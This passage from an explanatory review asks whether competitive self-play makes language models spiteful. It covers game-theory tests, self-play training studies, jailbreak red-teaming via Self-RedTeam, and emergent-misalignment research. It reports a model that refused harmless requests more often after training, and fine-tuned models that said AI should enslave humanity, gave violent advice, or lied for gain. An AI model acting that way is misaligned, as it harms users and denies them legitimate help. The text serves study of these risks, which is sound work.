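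Macé and colleagues recommend applying the same principle to training, by selecting models on absolute rather than relative performance. This is easy in a trading game, where each player could be scored by the value of what it ends up with, but impossible in a game such as chess, which has no absolute score.

### Tests that can measure the weight

Economists and psychologists have several measures of how much one person values another's payoff, though not all of them can detect spite. Researchers now use these measures on language models, including models trained on the prisoner's dilemma.

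The simplest is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. In a typical version, the dictator divides 100 tokens, and people usually give away 20 to 30. But the total is fixed, as in chess, so the game can't distinguish spite from selfishness. Each token given away leaves the dictator with one fewer, and according to the formula, a player gives something only if $w$ is above 1. Spiteful and selfish players both keep everything. A constant $w$ also doesn't fully describe people, since they give about a quarter rather than all or nothing. If a model gave less after self-play, that would show it had become less generous, but it wouldn't reveal ill will.

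Tests of social value orientation vary the exchange rate between the two payoffs. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave language models the standard version, which consists of six items with nine allocations each. One item runs from (85, 85) to (85, 15), so harming the other costs nothing. Another runs from (85, 15) to (100, 50), where a player has to give up 15 points to cost the other 35. The score is an angle computed from the average payoffs chosen for oneself and for the other:

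$$\text{SVO} = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{c}_{\text{other}} - 50}{\bar{c}_{\text{self}} - 50}\right)$$

The test classes a person as altruistic above 57.15°, cooperative from 22.45° to 57.15°, individualistic from −12.04° to 22.45°, and competitive below −12.04°.

These labels can hide mild spite. A player with $w = -0.2$ chooses (85, 15) when harming the other doesn't reduce its own payoff, but (100, 50) when it does. Over all six items, it averages 92.5 for itself and 44.2 for the other, which gives an angle of −7.8° and the label "individualist". With $w = +0.2$ the angle is +7.8° and the label is the same. The player accepts a lower payoff to harm the other only when $w$ falls below about −0.43, and its angle then drops to −16.3°. An experimenter looking for a small shift toward hostility should therefore report the angle and the answers to individual items as well as the category.

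Games in which players must give something up to harm others test for spite more directly. In the money-burning game, for example, players can spend their own money to destroy someone else's. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes a version in which people could use 40 pence they were given to reduce the bonuses of others who had completed a set of tasks. The instructions made clear that nobody would gain financially from this. But the designers still expected disapproval to be the main motive, because some of the targets had earned their bonus by looking up a language model's answer.

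Many games of this kind have the same difficulty, because people also pay to harm those they think deserve it. In *Outraged AI* (2025), language models and people see how a dictator divides 30 points and can pay up to 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a game in which a model gives its partner 50 points, learns that the partner gave nothing back, and can then pay 6 points to take away 30. Taken at face value, accepting that offer implies a $w$ below −0.2, the same threshold as choosing (4, 0) over (5, 5). But a model may accept because it objects to the partner's conduct, and have no ill will toward anyone who behaves decently. A game isolates spite only if the target has done nothing wrong and the harm neither deters anyone nor improves the model's rank.

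Questionnaires are the easiest method to run. In a rivalry questionnaire, respondents rate how far they agree with statements about wanting to outdo others or see them fail. Researchers can use it to ask about the motive directly, which they cannot do with a game, but the answers are only self-reports. Such reports can be unreliable in people, as a review of research on revenge cited by Macé and colleagues shows. When asked why they took revenge, people mention deterrence, but when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to the original offence than to preventing future ones. With a language model, training may also change how the model describes itself without changing how it acts, or the reverse.

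### What else moves the scores

Even a well-designed test can give different results for reasons unrelated to $w$. Saponara and colleagues tested eight language models and changed only how they presented the items. They told the model either that it was a participant and should make the choice it preferred, or that it was an expert predicting what a participant would prefer. With the options in their usual order, this change moved GPT-5.4 from a self-interested score to a prosocial one. Reversing the order of the options lowered scores on average, though GPT-5.4's rose.

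The scores also didn't predict how the models played the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim 75% of a pot or pass and let it grow. When the researchers assigned a social value orientation in the prompt, the models mostly followed it, and those with more prosocial profiles passed more often. The models could evidently act on a stated preference, even though they hadn't shown a stable one of their own on the test. Still, all the average scores lay between about 8° and 37°, so none of these models scored as competitive on any version of the test.

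The size of the payoffs can also affect a model's choices. It wouldn't affect a player who maximized $x + wy$, because multiplying every payoff by ten gives $10x + 10wy$, which ranks the options the same way. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against their own copies, with the payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Depending on the factor, Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27% and 91% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much less, from 37% to 45%, but still more than chance would explain.

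Han and colleagues also gave each player a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona. With larger payoffs, the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini, but Grok and Qwen still cooperated more under the selfish persona. A researcher who tested for hostility at only one payoff scale could easily mistake a reaction to the size of the payoffs for a social preference.

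### Competitive play and cooperation in 25 models

The largest comparison so far, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Its results fit the pattern that the algebra predicts. All the models scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitive play, but their cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. How a model competes is therefore a very poor guide to how it behaves when both sides could gain.

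The competition category contains only three kinds of auction and Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. Affonso places matching pennies, the clearest zero-sum game in the set, under coordination. The auctions aren't purely zero-sum, and one of them, the Vickrey auction, could reveal spite. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a selfish bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. A spiteful bidder who expects to lose has a reason to bid more and make the winner pay more. Affonso reports that the models bid close to what the item was worth to them, which is mild evidence against strong spite.

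The differences in cooperation are striking, but low cooperation is not a sign of ill will. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Let $w$ be the weight a player gives its partner's score relative to its own. In a single round, cooperating with a cooperator is worth $3 + 3w$ and exploiting it is worth 5, so a player cooperates only if $w$ is above 2/3. Against a defector, the threshold is 1/4. Any player with $w$ below 1/4 therefore defects in both cases, whether it is mildly kind, selfish or spiteful. GPT-5 Nano's near-constant defection is what we would expect from a purely selfish player.

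A high cooperation rate can also mislead, because most games lasted ten rounds and a selfish player may cooperate to keep its partner cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. The last round is therefore a better guide to $w$ than the overall rate, although Affonso cautions that Claude may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

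The stag hunt, one of the games in the set, could detect spite fairly cleanly. Two players who both hunt the stag get 4 each, while one who hunts a hare when the other hunts the stag gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Only a player with $w$ below −1/4 would choose the hare against a partner who is sure to hunt the stag. Affonso included fixed opponents that always make the same choice, but his overall coordination score combines the stag hunt with matching pennies and other games in which the same choice has a different meaning.

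The comparison can't show what caused the differences. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash, but developers change many parts of the training at once between generations. The newest and largest models also played each combination of game and opponent only once. To find out what self-play does to $w$, an experimenter would have to give the same model general-sum choices before and after self-play, with the same wording and payoffs, and compare it with a copy that had practised the same skills without an opponent.

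## What self-play on language games has been found to change

Researchers have trained language models by self-play mostly to find out whether it improves reasoning, bargaining or safety. Their results show fairly clearly which skills it teaches. There is much less evidence about its effect on attitudes, although some experiments come close to testing one.

SPAG, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt at self-play on a language game. It used only Adversarial Taboo, the secret-word game mentioned earlier. Training was offline, so the model first played a batch of games and then learned from the records. Cheng and colleagues reported that this improved the model's reasoning. Later teams have looked for the same effect with more games and with training that updates the model as it plays.

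### Better mathematics from three games

Liu and colleagues trained models on tic-tac-toe, three-card poker and the trading game for 400 steps, which took about a day on eight high-end processors. They then gave the models eight reasoning tests unrelated to games: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many subjects. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Its average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and three runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same result. Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4%.

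For comparison, the researchers trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. These copies learned the same games but never played to win.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitating a larger model's games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
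| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better than imitation in every case, but the three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the two models that had already been through further training gained 2 points or less. The largest effects were therefore in the models least like the ones people worry might become hostile, since a base model has no settled assistant character that self-play could damage.

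To find out what had carried over from poker to mathematics, Liu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1, read 290 poker games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. It found three habits that occurred in both. Late in training, the trained model worked through cases one at a time in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, since most mathematics problems don't call for them. It looked for recurring patterns in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions.

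The mathematics scores rose during training that contained no mathematics problems, which is better evidence that the habits came from the games than the similar percentages are. The percentages don't prove it, because a model may work through cases in mathematics even if it has never played poker.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 only about patterns of reasoning, so they don't know how often the model wrote about beating or hurting its opponent, or whether such remarks became more common. The update rule doesn't determine whether they would, as an earlier section explained, but researchers could find out with little extra work from the same transcripts.

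### Training against an opponent that never changes

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base against three fixed opponents: a player that moved at random, Mistral-Small-3, and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. The table compares the Gemini run with self-play. For self-play, the win rate is against the model's own version from 16 steps earlier.

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Trained by self-play: wins against its earlier version |
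|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

They conclude that the first model was exploiting fixed habits in Gemini's play, while the second kept facing new challenges and had to keep learning. The win rates alone can't establish this, because a model that was improving generally would also win more and more often against a fixed opponent. The self-play model's average win rate against a Gemini model did rise, from 12.5% to 67.4% over the 400 steps. Its win rate against itself stayed near 50% because its opponent was never more than 16 steps behind.

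The reasoning tests provide stronger evidence. The model averaged 43.4% after playing poker against itself, 29.6% after playing against Mistral, and 33.4% after playing against Gemini, which was slightly less than before any training. Whatever the model learned in order to beat Gemini was of little use elsewhere, as one would expect if it had mostly learned Gemini's weaknesses.

A model trained this way is also the most likely to develop ill will toward a particular party, because it plays the same rival in every game. It could, however, learn that rival's weaknesses without wishing it harm. The earlier test comparing a competitor with a stranger could distinguish such knowledge from ill will if Gemini were used as the competitor, but Liu and colleagues measured only game results and reasoning.

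### A game about deception

The self-play models also improved at games they had never played. Liu and colleagues tested them against Gemini-2.0-Flash on three such games. In Snake, players compete for apples on a grid, and Pig Dice is a push-your-luck game. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to identify it.

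| Version of Qwen3-4B | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned version | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |
| Base model after self-play on three games | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

Self-play raised the model's win rate in a game about lying from 49.6% to 84.0%, but the instruction-tuned version, which had no such game training, already won 75.5% of its games. Much of the improvement probably comes from learning to follow the rules and answer in the right format. This is almost certainly the case in Pig Dice, where the base model won almost no games and the instruction-tuned version won nearly all of them.

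The win rate also covers the whole game, so it doesn't separate skill at lying from skill at spotting lies. The rules require one player to mislead the other, so doing that well counts as playing to win, the mildest of the four meanings of "competitive". The result would be worrying if the model also began to mislead people in tasks where nobody had asked it to, but these tests don't check for that.

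### Twenty-nine families of games

A model soon exhausts what it can learn from three games. When Li and colleagues repeated this kind of training on the same three games, between 25% and 31% of matches were draws by the end, and a model learns nothing from a game that always ends in a draw. They report that the MARSHAL team, who trained a similar system by self-play on three hand-written text games, also found the supply of games to be the main limit, and that MARSHAL also improved at reasoning outside its games.

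The researchers therefore had GPT-5 propose new games for their own system, GameSmith. Of its 80 proposals, 26 passed a series of automatic checks. In one check, a second model had to program the same game from its description and get the same results. Together with the original three, this made 29 families of games, which the system expanded into 336 variants by changing the rules, the board size or the wording of the description.

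The model first learned to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which had played these games against itself. It then trained by playing against its own copy. On 13 reasoning tests, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 45.5% to 62.5% in the first stage and to 64.9% in the second, so imitation produced 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained. On three other models, the self-play stage added 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points.

Imitating play from more families of games raised the average score from 59.1% with 4 families to 63.5% with 23, with the number of recorded games held constant. Imitating the same teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, with no games, gave 60.8%. Imitating games worked somewhat better than imitating those solutions for three of the four models and clearly worse for the fourth.

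Li and colleagues measured reasoning and win rates, but not how the models treat others. If someone found a change in attitude, they would need to test after each training stage to tell which one caused it, because the model learns to copy a teacher's way of writing about opponents in the first stage and is rewarded for beating an opponent only in the second.

There are five families of negotiation games, including the original trading game, and in each one the winner is the player whose holdings grew more in value. Li and colleagues told GPT-5 that both sides must be able to gain from a trade, since otherwise sensible players would never trade and every game would be a draw. Suppose the only available trade would raise the value of the model's holdings by 5 and its partner's by 6. Both would be better off, but the model would lose the game, whereas if it refused the trade, it would get a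 draw.

Training therefore rewards the model for turning down a good deal when the other side benefits more. The model has to guess when this is the case, because it doesn't know what the goods are worth to its partner. A model that brought this habit to ordinary bargaining would do real damage, even without ill will. Liu and colleagues, whose trading game is scored the same way, acknowledge that a game's design may build in biases that affect how a model reasons. In GameSmith, the model's win rate in negotiation matches against an instruction-tuned Qwen model rose from 43.6% to 48.7% during self-play, but a win rate doesn't show whether the model had started to refuse trades that would have helped both sides.

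### Changing the weight on the other player's score

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) varied how competitive a game was and kept nearly everything else the same. They used Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each item has a different value to each player, and neither knows the other's values. The players discuss the division, then each privately submits a list of the items they are taking. If the two lists don't add up to the whole collection, both players get nothing.

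If one player's items are worth $X$ to it and the other's are worth $Y$ to the other, the first player's reward is

$$R = X + \lambda Y$$

This is the formula from the previous section, with $\lambda$ in place of $w$. Liao and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for a cooperative version, $\lambda = 0$ for a mixed version in which players are rewarded only for their own items, and $\lambda = -1$ for a strictly competitive, zero-sum version. The zero-sum version rewarded the model for acting as a thoroughly spiteful player would in the original game.

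In each round, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against its own copy, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues that earned an above-average reward. They repeated this for up to ten rounds and also had people play against the cooperative and mixed versions.

| Version | Average score with its own copy | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
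| Mixed ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

Nearly all of this improvement came from reaching valid agreements more often. In the mixed version, the share of self-play games that ended in one rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. Among games with people that ended in an agreement, scores didn't rise during training. The model had learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, but it had not become a better negotiator.

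In the strictly competitive version of the game, the model didn't improve against GPT-4, and in early trials about 95% of its games with people ended without an agreement. This is partly because a failed deal gives both players 0, so a player who is about to come out behind does better by blocking the deal. Few games earned a positive reward, which left the model little to learn from, so the researchers also trained it on games that ended in an agreement but scored zero.

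From these few examples the model picked up the strange convention of submitting the items that the other player should receive. Suppose there are 3 books, 2 hats and 1 ball, and the model is to get 1 book and both hats. It submits the other player's share, 2 books and the ball. If the other player is a copy with the same convention, it submits 1 book and both hats, and the lists still add up. A person submits their own 2 books and ball, so the lists come to 4 books, no hats and 2 balls, and the deal fails.

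The convention explains the failed deals well enough without any wish to harm, although a model that ruins 19 deals out of 20 after training to make others lose would look spiteful. It also shows that self-play can teach a model something that works only with its own copy, even though it has no particular rival. Anyone who uses bargaining to test a model's attitude after self-play needs to rule out misunderstandings like this one.

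Liao and colleagues took one measurement related to character. They had GPT-4 flag messages in which the model misstated what an item was worth to it, proposed an impossible division or contradicted what the players had agreed. During training, the share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed version and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. A 2017 study of the same game had found that self-play made models lie more.

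This is encouraging, but the measure counts honest mistakes along with lies, and GPT-3.5 made many mistakes at the start. The researchers also didn't apply the measure to the strictly competitive version, where one would most expect deception. The objective did affect how openly the models talked. Cooperative dialogues grew longer, and the models often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them, while dialogues in the mixed version grew shorter.

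The study tested the three trained models only on the game itself, though they would have been well suited to a test of social preference. They began as the same model, played the same game, and differed mainly in the sign of $\lambda$. If the model trained with $\lambda = -1$ had gone on to harm others at its own expense in unrelated tasks, and the other two had not, that would have been strong evidence that competitive reward can change a model's disposition.

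Liao and colleagues also suggest that self-play may work more like training in a varied population than like one player facing itself, because language models learn from many people's writing and can take on different personas in different contexts. If so, two copies with the same weights won't necessarily play as the same character, which complicates the argument from shared weights.

### One model as attacker and defender

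Board games reward both players for the same kind of behaviour, but the game described in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards them for opposite kinds. In the paper's system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both an attacker, who tries to get a harmful answer, and a defender, who tries not to give one.

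The attacker starts with a request that is either harmful or harmless. It rewrites a harmful request so that the harm is harder to recognise, and a harmless one so that it looks suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten request and responds to it. A separate judge model classifies whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns points for avoiding harmful responses, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. Each player can reason privately before it writes.

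Liu, Jiang and colleagues justify the method with a short proof. The proof assumes a judge that rates each exchange from −1 to 1, where 0 or above is safe and a plain refusal gets 0. At equilibrium the defender must average at least 0, because it could refuse everything. If some request led to a rating below 0, the attacker could do better by always sending it, which is impossible at equilibrium. A defender at equilibrium therefore answers every request safely. Real training may never reach equilibrium, and the guarantee depends on how accurately the judge rates safety.

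They started from a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The first two columns of the table give the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded in two tests. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. For both trained models, the training also included ordinary conversation.

| Model | WildJailBreak attacks that succeeded | DAN attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
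|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 93.7% | 99.2% |
| Meta's own safety-trained version | 67.5% | 53.3% | 98.4% |
| Trained only as defender | 43.2% | 45.2% | 89.4% |
| Trained by self-play | 24.0% | 39.6% | 80.6% |

Self-play made the model much harder to trick than training on a fixed set of attacks did. It also produced more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender, where the attacker settled on a few successful patterns, much as the poker player did against Gemini. But the model refused harmless requests more often after self-play, and its answers to general questions became somewhat worse than the starting model's.

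The model that Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained through self-play repeatedly practised deceiving its opponent, yet it became less willing to give harmful answers. The other half of its training rewarded that reluctance, which could have hidden any bad effect of the attacking. They also trained a copy purely as an attacker, but their main safety comparison leaves it out. Testing that copy as an ordinary assistant would have been much more revealing. Their evaluations covered safety, general ability and the variety of the attacks. These don't show whether the model became hostile to rivals, because a model can refuse to help with a crime and still prefer to see a competitor fail.

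As a side effect of self-play, the model sometimes refused to write an attack when it played the attacker, although a refusal is unlikely to win the game. Liu, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the shared parameters and regard it as a useful safety feature. If they are right, caution learned as the defender carried over to the attacker role. Telling the model which role it is playing therefore doesn't always separate what it learns in each, although it did in the matching pennies example.

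Another possible explanation is that the starting model had once been through safety training, and further training may have brought back some of its old refusals. But if habits do carry over between roles, harmful ones could also carry over from the attacker to the assistant that people use. Liu, Jiang and colleagues consider the risk from leftover attacking skill minimal because the defence works so well. They note that training the two players separately could reduce the risk but would take more computing power.

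AdvGame also trains an attacker against a defender, but it gives each player its own weights, and its objective isn't zero-sum. Because the weights are separate, the model that people will use isn't trained to attack, and training the defender to be cautious doesn't weaken the attacker. However, each network faces the same opponent throughout training, so it can specialise against that opponent in the ways described earlier.

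The case against a zero-sum objective is that it rewards the attacker for anything that counts against the defender, whether or not it exposes a real weakness. Self-RedTeam has to give its attacker an extra reward for keeping the original intent of each request. Even so, when the attacker faced a fixed defender, only about half of its rewritten requests kept that intent late in training. Without the zero-sum rule, a designer can reward the attacker only for useful attacks. Dropping the rule also weakens the reason to worry about spite, because the defender's loss is no longer automatically the attacker's gain.

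### Why better reasoning cannot settle the question

None of the evaluations described above offers the trained model a choice between payoffs such as (5, 5) and (4, 0) outside its game, or compares how it treats a competitor and a stranger. The most consistent finding is that reasoning improves, which may reflect general skill but does not show whether self-play also makes the model hostile.

It supports only the first half. Suppose self-play has taught a model both to work through cases carefully and to want its rivals to fail. The first habit would raise its score on a mathematics test, but the second would have no effect because there is nobody to harm. In the formula $U = x + wy$, the test contains no $y$, so $w$ can't affect the answer. Someone who expects hostility to develop would therefore predict the same gain in reasoning as someone who doesn't.

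The gains suggest that habits from poker carried over to algebra, so we can't assume that whatever a model learns in a game stays there. Hostility to opponents might not spread in the same way, because it helps with far fewer problems than working through cases does. That is a guess about how these networks generalise, though, and reasoning tests can't check it.

Better reasoning could distort even a proper test of hostility. A model that calculates better might defect more often in a prisoner's dilemma because it has worked out that defecting gives it a higher score, and this would happen however it had learned to calculate. The comparison proposed earlier therefore includes a copy that practised the same skills without an opponent.

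Liu and colleagues have already trained two models that come close to this, both starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. One was trained by self-play and averaged 44.5%, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems and averaged 46.0%. Giving both models the same general-sum choices would be a first test that needs no further training. Since neither model began as an assistant, the result might not apply to the chatbots people use, and it would be worth repeating the comparison with the instruction-tuned Qwen model that the team also trained by self-play.

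## How narrow training can change a model's wider character

The self-play studies didn't test for hostility, so the worry about it rests mainly on experiments without games. In these experiments, training a model on one narrow task changed how it behaved on many unrelated ones.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues made the discovery by accident, as they describe in *Emergent Misalignment*. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code for a study of whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no.

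Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer whose code had a security hole that the answer didn't mention. The test prompts had nothing to do with code. In one, the user asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, and in another, the user just said they felt bored.

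After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's summary of the research. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers said AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. Because the researchers selected the questions, the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of up to 50% across the models tested.

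*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two controls that help to identify the cause. The effect didn't appear when the training answers contained secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning on programming isn't enough to produce it. It also didn't appear when the answers contained insecure code but the request gave an educational reason for wanting it. The model in this second control still learned to write insecure code, and the only difference was that it wasn't betraying a user who expected working code.

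In another comparison, Betley and colleagues used base models, which have not yet learned to act as an assistant, and varied how the text labelled the two speakers. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Training data | Speakers labelled as two users | Speakers labelled as user and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Insecure code | 5.6% | 58.2% |

The same bad code had about ten times the effect when it came from an assistant rather than a stranger on a forum. One plausible reason is that only the assistant has a duty to the person asking.

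The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers to questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and then trained copies of GPT-4o on those answers. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice.

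The size of the effect depends heavily on the training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but only once three quarters of the code was insecure. They also brought the misaligned model almost back to normal with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase the misalignment, but the researchers then found that the good and bad examples differed in length. After they removed that difference, the models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

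### Training examples as evidence about a character

In the persona account introduced earlier, each training example is evidence about its writer. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's code is unlikely to be a competent and ethical assistant, and more likely to be malicious, careless or sarcastic. A model has learned from human writing which traits go together, so training on such code will shift its picture of the assistant toward those characters and the other ways they tend to behave.

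Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the argument more exact. Let $M$ be a malicious character, $H$ a helpful one, and $e$ a training example:

$$\frac{P(M \mid e)}{P(H \mid e)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(e \mid M)}{P(e \mid H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely each character was to write the example. Suppose the model starts out treating a malicious assistant as 1,000 times less likely than a helpful one, and the malicious one is ten times as likely to leave a security hole without mentioning it. The odds that the assistant is malicious are 1 to 100 after one example, even after three, and 1,000 to 1 in favour after six. In the educational control, the user asked for insecure code, which both characters would write about equally often, so the ratio was close to 1 and the odds hardly moved however many examples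 there were.

Training by imitation can have a similar result to this calculation, although fine-tuning doesn't actually carry it out and takes far more than six examples. If the model has already learned to write as a malicious character, strengthening that character makes all 6,000 answers more probable at once, which may be easier than learning a separate rule about Python. Wang and colleagues give essentially this explanation. The change then affects answers to other questions, because the same character influences those too.

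An account like this is easy to fit to results after the fact, since almost any behaviour suits some character. It is more convincing when researchers can use measurements made before the narrow training to predict its effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varies a great deal from question to question. They could partly predict this variation from the original model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads a text. The model's existing associations with a question therefore seem to influence how misaligned its answer will be after training.

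### What researchers have found inside the models

If training strengthens a character that the model already knows, the model's activations should contain some trace of that character. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad answers and picked the 1,000 features, out of about 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour.

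Ten features stood out. The most powerful, called the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several of the other features related to sarcasm, and one to conflict in fan fiction.

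Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with the features that had this effect, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. The theme of domination is relevant to games because it could also appear in a story about a ruthless competitor. Researchers could check directly whether playing to win activates these features.

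Anthropic's persona vectors are a simpler tool. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to compute one. The researcher collects activations from responses that show a trait, such as malice, and from responses that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Adding a multiple of the trait's vector $v$ to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Measuring activations along $v$ shows whether training is pushing the model toward the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, the vector for "evil" breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Training and prompt instructions both shift activations along the same vectors, which suggests that both select among characters the model already has. A researcher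 could build a vector for spite in the same way and measure activations along it during self-play.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any misaligned training, which is better evidence of a cause than finding them in a model that already misbehaves. But the internal evidence is still disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* finds little sign of stable internal changes that mark the onset of misalignment, and suggests that some of the reported effects come from superficial properties of the training data.

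### Training on a personality questionnaire

A study of personality bears more directly on hostility than the insecure-code experiment does, because it measured attitudes to other people's suffering. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied three traits that psychologists group together: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends). They fine-tuned seven models on standard questionnaires, with every item answered as someone extreme in the trait would answer it. The Machiavellian data had only 36 items, and the combined data for all three traits had about 140.

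Training changed the models' behavior even on tests that shared no items with the training data. In dilemmas where both major schools of ethics reject the harmful option, the models trained on all three dark traits chose it 44% of the time, compared with 22% before training. They also told more lies that raised their own payoff at another player's expense, an average of 1.4 out of a possible 3, up from 1.0. Models trained on the opposite answers scored lower on the dark traits than the original models.

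Each lie benefited the model that told it, so the lies don't reveal spite. The closest thing to a measure of spite was a questionnaire scale on which a low score means taking pleasure in other people's pain. The average fell from 4.6 to 2.4 out of 5 in the Machiavellian models. The drop is large, but the scores are self-reports from models that had just learned to fill in questionnaires as unpleasant people would.

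The traits also didn't stay separate, since the models scored highest on Machiavellianism whichever trait the researchers trained. If models tend to learn such traits together, one that learned rivalry from a game could also learn manipulation. But these models learned from answers that openly endorsed manipulation and callousness, and a move in a board game implies much less about the character of whoever makes it.

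### From imitation to reinforcement learning

In all the training described so far, the model imitated bad answers that someone else had written. Self-play instead trains the model on scores for its own responses. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so it might convey less about character.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers in four subjects. Many of the resulting models became broadly misaligned. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, although safety training had made no clear difference when GPT-4o learned by imitation. The researchers suggest that the starting model's behaviour may matter more in reinforcement learning, which can only reward things the model already sometimes does. The written reasoning of some trained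 models described the model as having a "bad boy" persona.

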